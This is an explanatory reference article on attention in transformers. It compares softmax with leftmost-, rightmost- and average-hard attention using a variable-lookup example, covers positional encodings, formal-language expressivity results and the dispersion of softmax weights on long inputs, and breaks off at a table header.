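# Hard and soft attention in transformers, and the bias toward the closest match

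## How attention works, and what happens when several positions match

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols) and lets each position in the sequence collect information from other positions through a step called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it. For each position, attention scores how well the other positions match what that position needs, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the positions' contents. More than one position can match, in which case the standard formula blends their contents.

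### From query to output

Each position $i$ carries a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token and whatever the network has worked out about it so far. Three learned matrices turn this vector into three new ones. The query $q_i$ encodes what position $i$ needs, the key $k_i$ encodes what it has to offer to others, and the value $v_i$ is the content it passes on. The score of position $j$ for the query at position $i$ is a scaled dot product:

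$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of components in a key. The division keeps scores from growing too large. If the components of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so vectors with more components tend to produce larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores push the next step into a region where gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust the network, almost vanish. Their keys had 64 components, so the divisor was 8.

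The next step is softmax, which turns scores into attention weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The temperature, $\tau$, is 1 in ordinary transformers. Because of the exponential, the weights depend only on the differences between scores. At temperature 1, a position that scores 1 higher than another gets about 2.7 times its weight, and one that scores 4 higher gets about 55 times its weight. Lowering the temperature increases these ratios. Attention with softmax weights is called soft attention. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* that it never gives a visible position a weight of exactly 0, or of exactly 1 unless that position is the only one visible.

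Each such computation, with its own three matrices, is called a head. A layer runs several heads in parallel, combines their outputs, and then applies a small feed-forward network to each position separately. The original transformer used eight heads per attention block, with six layers to encode the source sentence and six to generate the translation. Models that generate text from left to right add causal masking, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before softmax. Those positions then get zero weight, so each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

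### Three matches and one answer

Take the input "x=3, y=7, x=5, z=1, x=2, x?", where the last item asks for the current value of x. Treat each assignment as a single position whose key encodes the variable's name and whose value is the number. (In a real model the name and the number would be separate tokens, which an earlier layer would have to bring together, and the query's own position would be visible too. The example ignores both complications.)

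Suppose the three x positions each score 4 and the other two score 0. Since $e^4 \approx 54.6$ and $e^0 = 1$, the denominator of the softmax is $3 \times 54.6 + 2 \approx 165.8$. Each x position gets a weight of about 0.33, while y and z get 0.006 each. The output is 3.34, a value that x never had, whereas attention to the closest match returns 2.

| Rule | x=3 | y=7 | x=5 | z=1 | x=2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
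| Softmax, temperature 4 | 0.268 | 0.098 | 0.268 | 0.098 | 0.268 | 3.46 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 0.329 | 0.006 | 0.329 | 0.006 | 0.329 | 3.34 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.0001 | 0.333 | 0.0001 | 0.333 | 3.33 |
| All weight on the closest match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Lowering the temperature removes y and z from the mixture but leaves the three x positions equally weighted, because temperature acts on differences between scores and these three scores are equal. The output approaches 10/3. A later layer can't recover the right answer from this output alone, because the head also returns 3.34 for the rearranged input "x=2, y=7, x=3, z=1, x=5, x?", where the right answer changes to 5.

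The same head works well when only one position matches. On "x=3, y=7, z=1, x?" the matching x gets a weight of 0.96 and the output is 3.04, which is close enough for a later layer to round to 3.

Vaswani and colleagues already noted that averaging reduced what they called "effective resolution", and they added multiple heads to counteract this. More heads help when each can score positions differently, but a second head that also gives the three x positions equal scores just puts equal weight on them again.

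Whether 3.34 is a bad answer depends on the task. It is nearly perfect for someone who wants the mean of all the values x has held, which is 3.33. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, call a function sharp if its output depends on only a constant number of its inputs, however many there are. The maximum of a list is sharp, since it equals one item, but the average is not. Looking up the latest value of x is also sharp. Yang and colleagues make a similar distinction between fields. They consider soft weights well suited to translation, where a word in one language often corresponds loosely to several in another, but poorly suited to integer arithmetic, logical reasoning and computer programs.

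When several positions match, a head can average them or pick one. In *The Neural Data Router*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) gave an early argument for attending to the closest match in many algorithmic tasks, because these tasks consist of local computations that have to happen in the right order.

In the literature, "closest" can mean either most similar in content or nearest in the sequence. *Learning to Unknot* (2020), a paper on neural networks and knot theory, explains attention by comparing it with a database. An ordinary database returns the entry whose key is identical to the query, whereas attention weights every entry by how similar its key is to the query. By similarity, the three x positions are equally close. Csordás and colleagues use "closest" in the second sense. They rank positions by the distance $|i-j|$ and, when two are equally far away, count the one on the right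 as closer. This reference also uses "closest" for distance in the sequence unless it says otherwise. The closest match must still match the query's content, so z=1 in the example doesn't count for a query about x, even though it is nearer than x=5.

### Where a head gets information about order

Attention cannot pick out the latest x from content alone. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026), a survey of the remedies, explains that if scores depend only on what the tokens are, shuffling the input shuffles the outputs in the same way. Transformers therefore usually add a positional encoding, which comes in a few main forms.

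An absolute encoding adds to each token's vector a second vector that identifies its place in the sequence, taken either from a learned table or from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. A relative encoding makes the score depend on the distance between query and key, in the simplest case by adding a learned number for each distance or range of distances. Rotary encoding turns each query and key through angles proportional to its position, and the two rotations partly cancel in the dot product:

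$$(R_i q_i) \cdot (R_j k_j) = q_i \cdot (R_{j-i} k_j)$$

What remains depends on the contents and on the offset $j-i$.

The last option is to use no positional encoding. With causal masking, the model can still infer position, because position $i$ can attend only to the first $i$ positions. If the first token carries a 1 and all others a 0, a head that spreads its weight evenly outputs $1/i$ at position $i$, a construction that Yang and colleagues use in their proofs. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that the first layer of such a model can recover absolute positions and that later layers can use them to compute relative distances. Their theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but not whether training finds them.

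A relative position term can break the tie in the example. If it subtracts 1 from each score for every step between key and query, x=2 gets 86% of the weight and the output falls to 2.36. But the same penalty makes the output for y less accurate, because it favors nearby positions whether or not they match. The only assignment to y is four steps back, and the output falls from 6.71 without the penalty to 5.22 with it, when the correct answer is 7.

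Rotary encoding has become the standard choice for language models, according to *LeRoPE* (2026), a paper on learning its frequencies. Rotary encoding does not by itself favour the latest match, because its terms rise and fall periodically with distance. Li warns that a more distant key is not guaranteed a lower score. A head that uses this encoding has to learn any preference for the latest match from data.

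Some recent large models have dropped positional encoding. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, uses none. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 250 billion parameters that also uses none. Both models combine softmax attention with layers of linear attention, a variant that needs less computation. In Kimi K3, those layers carry forward a memory that gradually decays, and Li explains that the model gets its information about token order from this memory.

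Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, uses relative positions. Each of its attention layers learns a distance term that enters the scores directly, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026). Raschka found that in the layers that read the whole input, this term covers only the previous 1,024 tokens. If two equally good matches are both farther back than that, the term doesn't favor either one.

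### What the training data leaves open

If every input in a training set assigns each variable exactly once, an attention head can fit the data by averaging all matches, returning the latest match, or returning the first. These rules give different results only when a variable is assigned more than once, which never happens in training, so something other than the data must determine which rule the model learns.

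Inductive bias is the tendency, created by a model's architecture and training, to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. The idea goes back to Tom Mitchell, who argued in a 1980 paper, quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), that agreement with the observed examples is never enough to select one generalisation from all the candidates. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) separates restriction biases, which rule solutions out, from soft biases, which favour some solutions but leave all of them available. Its running example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that grows with the order of the term. This model fits a straight line to points on a straight line, but can still fit a curve if the data require one. An attention head that can return only one position has a restriction bias, while a head that can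 average, but favours the latest match until the data shift it elsewhere, has a soft bias.

A network's biases can come from its initial weights as well as its architecture. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) reports that choosing the initial weights by training them across many related tasks shrinks the differences between architectures and sometimes removes them. A finding that one kind of attention prefers the closest match therefore describes that attention combined with a particular way of training it.

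Researchers usually expose these hidden preferences by making the test problems bigger. Length generalisation means behaving correctly on inputs longer than any seen in training. For nested problems, the relevant length may be the depth of nesting; the expression ((4*7)+2) has a depth of two operations. Longer inputs tend to contain more matching positions that compete for attention weight, and more non-matching positions that each take a small share of it. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) proves, for several simplified settings, that a transformer generalises to longer sequences when its internal behaviour on them can be "simulated" by its behaviour on the shorter ones it trained on. However long the training inputs are, a model trained on inputs that assign x only once gets no practice in choosing between two values of x.

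In a typical experiment, Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models of about 107 million parameters from scratch on ten tasks, including copying, addition, sorting and parity. For most tasks, they trained on problems of up to 20 items and tested on problems of up to 40. Nearly every model was perfect or close to it at the training lengths, whatever its positional encoding. On longer problems, absolute and rotary encodings did poorly, a learned relative bias did best among the explicit encodings, and models with no positional encoding did as well or better. These were small models, each trained on a single task, so the ranking may not carry over to large language models. But the results show that a perfect score at familiar lengths is little evidence of which rule a model has learned.

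Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) write in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* that developers of large models mostly avoid the problem by continuing training on longer texts. Their experiments show that how a model is trained can matter a good deal even when its architecture stays fixed. They trained transformers with 400 million parameters on texts of about 2,000 tokens, using weight decay, a standard method that steadily shrinks the network's weights. Performance on longer texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then got worse. Without weight decay, performance on a long-context benchmark peaked 55% higher, at 44,000 steps, but then also declined. Dropout, which randomly blanks out some of the network's internal signals during training, held off the decline much better.

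With dropout, a modified three-billion-parameter model trained on 4,000-token texts retrieved a planted fact perfectly from texts 64 times as long. The result is striking for a model of this size, but the test contains only one matching fact, so a model could pass it and still answer 3.34 when asked for x.

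## Kinds of hard attention and how they break ties

Hard attention replaces softmax with a rule that gives all the weight to the top-scoring positions and exactly zero to the others. Versions of the rule differ only in how they assign the weight when several positions tie for the highest score, as the three assignments to x do.

### Three rules for a tie

For a query at position $i$, let $I$ be the set of visible positions that share the highest score:

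$$I = \{\,j : s_{ij} = \max_k s_{ik}\,\}$$

The three rules then assign these weights:

$$\text{leftmost-hard:}\quad \alpha_{ij} = 1 \text{ if } j = \min I, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

$$\text{rightmost-hard:}\quad \alpha_{ij} = 1 \text{ if } j = \max I, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

$$\text{average-hard:}\quad \alpha_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{|I|} \text{ if } j \in I, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Leftmost-hard and rightmost-hard attention are both forms of unique-hard attention, since all the weight goes to one position. Yang and colleagues trace unique-hard attention to a 2020 paper by Michael Hahn and average-hard attention to a 2019 paper by Jorge Pérez and co-authors. Pérez and co-authors used average-hard attention to prove that a transformer can carry out any computation if it is allowed to write intermediate steps.

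In "x=3, y=7, x=5, z=1, x=2, x?", the x positions score 4 and the other two score 0, so $I = \{1, 3, 5\}$. The table shows the outputs for queries about x, y, and w, a variable the input never assigns.

| Rule | x? | y? | w? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftmost-hard | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Rightmost-hard | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Average-hard | 3.33 | 7 | 3.6 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 3.34 | 6.71 | 3.6 |

Only one position matches y, so every hard rule returns exactly 7. For w, all five positions tie at a score of 0, and each rule still returns a number. A head that has to output "no match" needs an extra check, such as comparing the retrieved name with the requested one.

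*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) defines average-hard attention as the limit of softmax as the temperature goes to zero. This is why lowering the temperature moved the answer for x toward 10/3 rather than 2.

The hard rules treat scores as tied only when they are exactly equal. If x=2 scored 3.99 instead of 4, rightmost-hard attention would return 5, because x=5 would then be the last of the top scorers. Softmax's output would barely change. Exact ties are easy to arrange in proofs, since identical tokens without positional information have identical keys, but in a trained network three assignments to x would rarely have exactly equal scores.

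With causal masking, every visible position lies at or before the query, so the largest index in $I$ also has the smallest distance $i - j$. Rightmost-hard attention therefore attends to the closest match, as long as all matches score equally and above everything else. This doesn't hold in a bidirectional model. In "x=3, y=7, x=5, x?, z=1, x=2", the closest match is the 5 right before the query, but leftmost-hard attention returns 3 and rightmost-hard attention returns 2.

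### Hard attention as a model of real transformers

Practical transformers almost always use softmax attention. Theorists study hard attention partly because it makes proofs manageable and partly because trained transformers sometimes behave as if they used it. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2024) describes unique-hard attention as a "stepping-stone" to understanding real transformers. It cites earlier findings that trained heads often concentrate on very few positions, and that on strings of nested brackets the second layer learns something close to unique-hard attention.

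They also cite parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Researchers have set the weights of a soft-attention transformer by hand so that it computes parity, but training doesn't find such weights. A unique-hard transformer cannot compute parity, so on this task trained models behave more like unique-hard transformers than like what soft-attention transformers can do in theory.

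Unique-hard attention also makes it easier to prove that a model cannot do something. Each head passes on the content of one position, so a model with $H$ heads per layer and $L$ layers combines the contents of at most $(H+1)^L$ positions in any one output. With two heads and three layers, the limit is 27 positions, though which positions these are can depend on the whole input. *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention* (2026) contrasts such heads with average-hard and softmax heads, which may read all eligible positions at once. Its unique-hard heads break ties by a fixed order of priority among positions, which need not run from left to right. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, used hard attention to prove minimum lengths for a chain of thought, the intermediate text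 that a model writes before its answer.

The main objection to such proofs is that they may not apply to the transformers people use. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, point out that many proofs assume hard attention or numbers of unlimited precision, while real transformers use softmax and 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. They argue that assuming too much precision tends to overstate what transformers can do. Yang, Chiang and Angluin concede that their theorems do not apply to softmax attention. The results also depend on details that are easy to overlook. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) lists positional encodings, masking, precision, layer normalisation and the number of layers among the choices that can change the outcome, and the direction of tie-breaking can change it too.

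### Every star-free language from latest-match lookups

Theorists compare kinds of attention exactly by looking at which formal languages a transformer can recognise with each. A formal language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet, and a transformer recognises it by accepting the strings in the set and rejecting all others, whatever their length. Regular languages are those that a finite automaton can recognise. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads a string one symbol at a time.

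Star-free languages are the regular languages that can be built from single symbols by union, concatenation and complement, without an operator for "repeat any number of times". The strings ab, abab, ababab and so on form a star-free language because we can describe them using only prohibitions: no b at the start, no a at the end, and no aa or bb anywhere. The strings made up of an even number of a's do not form a star-free language, and neither do the strings in parity. Roughly, recognizing a star-free language never requires counting in cycles.

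Linear temporal logic describes the same languages with formulas that are true or false at each position of a string. Its most useful operator here is "since". The formula "$\varphi$ since $\psi$" is true at a position if $\psi$ was true at some earlier position and $\varphi$ has been true at every position in between. The statement "the current value of x is 2" becomes

$$(\text{no assignment to x}) \ \text{since} \ (\text{x=2})$$

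In the running example, this formula is true at the query. The same formula with x=5 is false, because x=2 comes in between.

Yang, Chiang and Angluin proved that transformers with unique-hard attention and masking, but without positional encodings, recognise exactly the star-free languages. They used linear temporal logic to prove both directions of this equivalence.

The translation from formulas to transformers reserves one component of each position's vector for each part of the formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Feed-forward networks compute "and", "or" and "not". For "$\varphi$ since $\psi$", a rightmost-hard head attends to the latest earlier position where $\varphi$ is false or $\psi$ is true, and returns the truth value of $\psi$ there. This value is correct because $\varphi$ holds at every position between that one and the current one. If $\psi$ is true at the selected position,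 the formula is true. If $\psi$ is false there, $\varphi$ must be false there too, so no earlier $\psi$ can make the formula true. For "the current value of x is 2", the head attends to the latest assignment to x and checks whether it is x=2.

For the opposite direction, they show that such a transformer can produce only finitely many different vectors, however long the input. Without positional encodings, a position's initial vector depends only on its symbol. After each layer, its vector depends on two earlier vectors: its own and that of the one position it attended to. The number of possible vectors therefore roughly squares with each layer, and for an alphabet of size $|\Sigma|$ it is at most

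$$(|\Sigma|+1)^{2^k} - 1$$

after $k$ layers. With two symbols, this bound is 8 after one layer, 80 after two and 6,560 after three. Finitely many vectors give finitely many scores, so a formula can go through every possible score, establish which is the highest, and use "since" to retrieve the value at the latest position that has it. Average-hard attention would break this argument if precision were unlimited, since averages such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 supply new values as the input grows. Such averages are also what allows average-hard attention to count.

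Rightmost-hard attention with causal masking is enough for the theorem. An older result in logic showed that the operator "since" can express every star-free language if the answer is read at the last position, so leftmost-hard heads and heads that look ahead add no expressive power. A transformer can therefore recognise any star-free language by composing lookups that each return the latest match.

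A second proof in the same paper breaks an automaton for a star-free language into a chain of simpler machines, in which each input either leaves the state alone or resets it to one particular state. Each machine's current state then depends only on its latest reset, which one rightmost-hard head can find. For example, the paper uses three two-state machines to build a counter that moves between 0 and 3 as it reads R and L and stays put at the ends.

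Depth matters in these constructions. For example, finding four a's in a row in a string of a's, b's and c's, ignoring any c's, takes four layers. Finding five in a row takes five layers, and adding more heads can't make up for a missing layer.

The theorem also requires strict masking, which stops a position from attending to itself. With ordinary causal masking, which allows this, a unique-hard transformer can't distinguish a symbol from an immediate repetition of it, so it can't recognise the language of repeated ab. Positional encodings extend what the transformer can recognise. With sine and cosine waves of rational frequencies, it can check that a string of a's has even length, though it still can't compute parity.

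One worked example resembles "x=3 … x?". The input alternates letters and digits, as in a3b2b1a2c1a1c3. For each digit, the program returns the digit that followed the previous occurrence of the same letter, or a question mark if there was none, so the output is a?b?b2a3c?a2c1. Because the letter and its digit are separate tokens, a first layer brings them together with a head that scores all positions equally. With strict masking and rightmost tie-breaking, this head always reads the position immediately to the left. A second layer finds the latest position that follows the same letter.

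### Leftmost-hard attention is weaker, and so is soft attention

Causal masking removes the symmetry between breaking ties to the left and breaking them to the right. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) proved in *Unique Hard Attention* that with causal masking and no positional encodings, leftmost-hard attention is strictly weaker than rightmost-hard attention.

Rightmost-hard heads can imitate a leftmost-hard head in two steps. The first step marks every position that has an earlier match. The earliest match is then the only match without a mark, so a second head can find it by attending to the unmarked match. In the running example, the first step marks everything after position 1, which leaves x=3 as the only unmarked assignment to x.

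The reverse doesn't work. A leftmost-hard head cannot, in general, even read the position immediately to its left. Once a match has appeared, later matches never change which one is leftmost, so all later positions with the same query get the same answer. The marking trick fails too, because it would have to mark matches that have another match after them, and causal masking hides later positions. Whether a match is the latest also depends on where the query is. For example, x=5 is the latest assignment to x for a query at position 4, but not for one at position 6.

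Jerad and colleagues showed that leftmost-hard attention corresponds to temporal logic with a single operator, "at some earlier position". The corresponding automata can never return to a state they have left, so they cannot track a variable whose value can change from 3 to 5 and back to 3, because that would require returning to the state for 3.

Li and Cotterell had already proved that soft attention corresponds to the same restricted logic when numbers have a fixed number of bits. Their proof uses the fact that attention weights below a certain size round to zero. Because the weights sum to one, only a limited number of positions can have nonzero weight. If more positions than this match equally well, all their weights round to zero and the head returns zero, as if nothing had matched. The weighted average therefore has at most a fixed number of terms, and a formula about earlier positions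 can describe its rounded value.

They also had to prove that soft attention can express the operator "at some earlier position" despite this limit. They do it with two layers. The first spreads its weight evenly over earlier matches and works until there are too many. The next step marks each match at which the first layer detected an earlier match. There can only be a limited number of marks, because the first layer stops detecting anything after that, so a second layer can attend to the marked positions without its weights vanishing. Their illustration assumes, for simplicity, that a head can cover only one position:

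| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a match | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First layer detects an earlier match | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Marked | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second layer detects an earlier mark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either layer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first layer wrongly outputs 0 at positions 4 and 5, where two matches precede the query, and the second layer corrects both errors.

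At fixed precision, soft, average-hard and leftmost-hard attention are equally powerful, and only rightmost-hard attention is more powerful. With unlimited precision, average-hard attention becomes more powerful than either kind of unique-hard attention.

This limitation means that, without positional encodings, no soft-attention transformer with fixed precision can report the latest value of a changing variable on inputs of every length, however many layers it has. It can detect that x=3, x=5 and x=2 all occurred, and to some extent in what order, but it can't track the order through an unlimited number of changes. Jerad and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why trained transformers sometimes fail to recall the most recently written value, and why penalties on distant positions help. The theorem doesn't cover training or distance penalties, so both suggestions go beyond it.

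Li and Cotterell's experiments fit the theory. They trained transformers of the kind in their theorem on 12 languages, using strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They did 15 runs per language, with five random seeds at each of three learning rates, and counted a language as learned if at least one run reached 100% accuracy. The transformers learned all five languages that the theory allows and none of the seven it excludes. On FIRST, where the first symbol decides the answer, the best run reached 100% and the average was 99.4%. On LAST, where the final symbol decides, the best run reached 64.8% and the average was 57.3%. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, reached 100% on every language in at least one run.

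Rounding cannot explain the failure on LAST. The models used 32-bit numbers, and at these lengths a head could still spread its weight over all earlier positions without any weight rounding to zero. The theorem rules out a solution that works for all lengths, but it does not rule out one for the lengths at which the models failed. Part of the explanation must therefore be what training finds, which the theorem does not address.

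LAST also weakens the argument from parity. A rightmost-hard transformer solves LAST with a single head, so it is a poor model of the transformers that failed to learn LAST. Jerad and colleagues therefore recommend leftmost-hard attention as the more faithful simplification of soft attention. The experiments support this recommendation for models without positional encodings.

### The latest match as computer memory

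A transformer with rightmost-hard attention is far more powerful when it can write a chain of thought, because it can use that text as memory. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) proved that such a transformer can efficiently simulate a random-access computer, an idealised machine that reads or writes any memory cell in one step. Textbooks usually give algorithms' running times for this kind of machine.

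Earlier proofs instead simulated a Turing machine, which has to move along a tape one cell at a time to reach data. A program that takes $t$ steps on a random-access computer can therefore require on the order of $t^2$ tokens. The new construction needs on the order of $t \log^2(n+t)$ tokens for an input of length $n$, or $t \log(n+t)$ if the program avoids multiplication, division and remainders. The second figure is the best possible up to a constant factor, since writing out a number takes at least as many tokens as it has digits.

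A language model can't erase what it writes, so the construction never overwrites a memory cell. Each time the program stores a value, the transformer appends a block with the address and the new value. To read a cell, one rightmost-hard head finds the latest block with the right address, and another layer retrieves the value from its known place in the block. The chain of thought is a long version of "x=3, y=7, x=5, z=1, x=2", and every read is a query like "x?".

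The transformer executes each instruction in four stages. It looks up which instruction comes next, which is also stored in memory, at address 0. It then reads the values that the instruction needs, computes the result in a feed-forward network, and writes the new blocks one symbol at a time. While it is writing, the latest match for an address might be a half-finished block, so it completes all its reads at the marker that ends the previous instruction and copies the results from there. Twenty bits are enough to address about a million cells, and an instruction that stores two 20-bit numbers takes 87 tokens.

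Li and colleagues also sketch why other kinds of attention can't do the same at fixed precision. One could try to give average-hard attention a preference for later positions by adding a term $m(j)$ that increases with position:

$$\text{score}(j) = \text{match}(j) + m(j)$$

The increase from one position to the next must be large enough to register at the available precision, so over a long text $m$ grows in proportion to length. A match's advantage over a non-match grows only with the number of bits in an address, which is roughly the logarithm of the length. Eventually, a recent position with the wrong address outscores an older one with the right address. With the distance penalty from the x example, this happens when the match is more than five steps back and a non-match is right next to the query.

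The conflict disappears if precision can grow with the logarithm of the length, because $m$ can then increase in ever smaller steps. Li and colleagues use a small multiple of $-1/(j+1)$, which breaks ties in favour of later positions but never outweighs a match. This lets average-hard attention find the latest match too, and a similar term lets softmax approximate rightmost-hard attention. But the formula needs high precision. Near position 1,000, it separates two neighbouring matches by about $6 \times 10^{-20}$. Standard 64-bit numbers close to 1 cannot represent so small a difference, let alone the 16-bit and 32-bit numbers that models normally use.

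The version with rightmost-hard attention has a different drawback, which is that its vectors must get wider as the computation gets longer, so longer problems need parameters that were never trained on shorter ones. Li and colleagues avoid this in two further constructions with average-hard attention and growing precision. One feeds vectors as well as tokens back into the model at each step, and the other adds a layer that carries a running memory from position to position. It is not known whether an ordinary transformer of fixed width could do without such additions. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) proves a parallel result for a stricter rule that counts a key only if it matches the query exactly.

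These are all proofs that suitable weights exist. Li and colleagues did not train any models and leave open whether a transformer could learn such a simulation from data.

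## Why softmax attention spreads out on longer inputs, and how far sharpening helps

The weight on a match can shrink even when no other position ties with it. In "x=3, y=7, z=1, x?", the only assignment to x scores 4 and the other two positions score 0, so x=3 gets 96% of the weight. If the input grows with assignments to other variables, all scoring 0, x=3 gets 36% of the weight at 100 positions and 5% at 1,000. Its score hasn't changed, but each new position adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax while the numerator for x=3 stays at about 54.6. Researchers call this dispersion, attention fading or attention dilution.

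### With bounded scores, every weight shrinks like 1/n

Veličković and colleagues proved that dispersion happens in every softmax head whose scores stay within fixed limits. Suppose all scores lie between $m$ and $M$, and call the difference $\delta = M - m$ the spread. The numerator of any weight is at most $e^{M/\tau}$. The denominator has $n$ terms, each of them at least $e^{m/\tau}$. Dividing one by the other gives an upper bound, and exchanging $m$ and $M$ gives a lower one:

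$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\delta/\tau} \;\le\; \alpha_{ij} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/\tau}$$

If the temperature $\tau$ and the spread $\delta$ between the highest and lowest scores stay constant as the input length $n$ grows, every weight is of order $1/n$, even at matching positions. Each weight is at most $e^{\delta/\tau}/n$. Halving the temperature squares the factor $e^{\delta/\tau}$, which can postpone the decay until inputs are much longer. Within softmax, only a temperature that falls toward zero or a spread that keeps growing with input length can prevent the decay.

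Their second theorem shows that scores stay within fixed limits in a transformer with a finite vocabulary. The vectors that enter the first layer come from a finite set, so they lie in a bounded region. A feed-forward network is a continuous function, so it maps this region to another bounded one. An attention layer outputs weighted averages of values, and an average can't lie outside the region the values span. After any fixed number of layers, queries and keys therefore lie in regions whose size doesn't depend on the input length $n$, and their dot products have fixed limits. All attention weights then fall below any threshold $\epsilon$ once $n$ exceeds $e^{\delta/\tau}/\epsilon$.

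The theorem still holds with positional encodings that keep the vectors bounded, such as sine waves and rotations. It does not apply to a head that sees only a fixed number of positions, or to one with a penalty that keeps growing with distance, because the scores then have no lower limit. It also does not apply to rules such as entmax, which can assign weights of exactly zero.

The theorem doesn't say how long an input has to be before dispersion matters. That depends on the spread, which Veličković and colleagues measured in Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, two open models from Google, on a file of about 4,000 tokens of code. The spread averaged 5.69 across the heads of the smaller model and 5.82 across those of the larger one. A head with a spread of 5.69 does best when one match has the highest score and all other positions share the lowest. The match then leads by $g = 5.69$, and its weight is

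$$\alpha = \frac{e^g}{e^g + n - 1}$$

Since $e^{5.69} \approx 296$, the match gets half the weight in an input of 297 positions, 7% at 4,000 and 0.03% at a million. A real match would usually get less, because some of the other positions would score above the minimum.

Individual heads differ widely from these averages. The widest spread in Gemma 2B was 14.78, which could keep half the weight on one match in an input of up to about 2.6 million positions. In Gemma 7B, the spreads ranged from 0.09 to 32.74. Typical heads in these models can't single out one token in a file of ordinary length, but a few might do so over very long inputs.

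Training doesn't make every spread that wide. Veličković and colleagues prove that the spread can't exceed a limit set by the lengths of the vectors and by how far the query and key matrices can stretch them. Most transformers restrict the lengths of the vectors, so a wide spread requires large numbers in the matrices, which noisy training data discourages. The pressure to sharpen a head further also disappears once the head is sharp enough for the training inputs. To put 95% of the weight on one of 16 positions, a head needs a lead of only 5.65. But with the same lead, the match gets 1.7% of the weight at 16,384 positions.

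### A head trained to find the maximum

In their main experiment, Veličković and colleagues gave a network with a single attention head a set of items, each with a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten class labels. The network had to output the label of the item with the highest priority. They trained it for 100,000 steps on sets of 5 to 16 items and then tested it on larger sets. Accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 89.7% with 128, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Guessing would get 10%. The attention weights focused sharply on the right item at the training sizes and spread more evenly as the sets grew beyond them. In Gemma 2B, the first layer's heads also spread their weight more evenly when the model had to find the maximum of a longer list.

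Besides dispersion, larger sets are harder because their two highest priorities tend to be closer together. The priorities come from a uniform distribution, so with $n$ items the expected gap between the highest and the second highest is $1/(n+1)$, which is 0.06 for 16 items and 0.00006 for 16,384. A head that scores items by priority therefore gives the right item a smaller lead over the runner-up as the set grows, and some of the errors would remain even if the head put all its weight on the top score.

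A cleaner argument that dispersion is harmful uses a set with one large item and $n-1$ copies of a smaller one. The large item's lead over the others doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, but its weight eventually falls below the smallest difference that the computer's number format can represent. The head's output is then identical to its output for a set without the large item, so a network that gets one set right must get the other wrong. This happens even if the weight decays somewhat more slowly than $1/n$, as long as it goes to zero.

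Dispersion can also carry over from one layer to the next. If every head in a layer spreads its weight evenly over the whole input, all positions receive the same average. In a network with only attention and feed-forward steps, all scores in the next layer would then be equal. Real transformers add each position's old vector to its new one, which keeps positions distinct and lets a later layer widen the gaps between scores again.

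### One changed symbol barely moves the output

Dispersion limits how much a single symbol can affect the output. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that changing any one symbol except the last changes a soft-attention transformer's output at the last position by at most a constant divided by the input length $n$. The last symbol is an exception because it feeds directly into that output.

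The proof follows the change through the layers. The vector at the changed position can move by a fixed amount, but the change reaches other positions only through attention, which multiplies it by a weight of order $1/n$. In later layers, a position also takes in the small changes at all other positions, but attention averages these, so their combined effect is still of order $1/n$. Feed-forward networks can enlarge a difference only by a fixed factor, and the number of layers is fixed, so the change in the output remains of order $1/n$.

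In the example at the start of this section, changing x=3 to x=8 should raise the answer by 5. The head's output rises by 4.8 with three positions, but by only 0.26 with 1,000.

Yang and colleagues list four assumptions behind the lemma and the ways in which researchers have dropped each of them:

| Assumption | Way around it | Catch |
|---|---|---|
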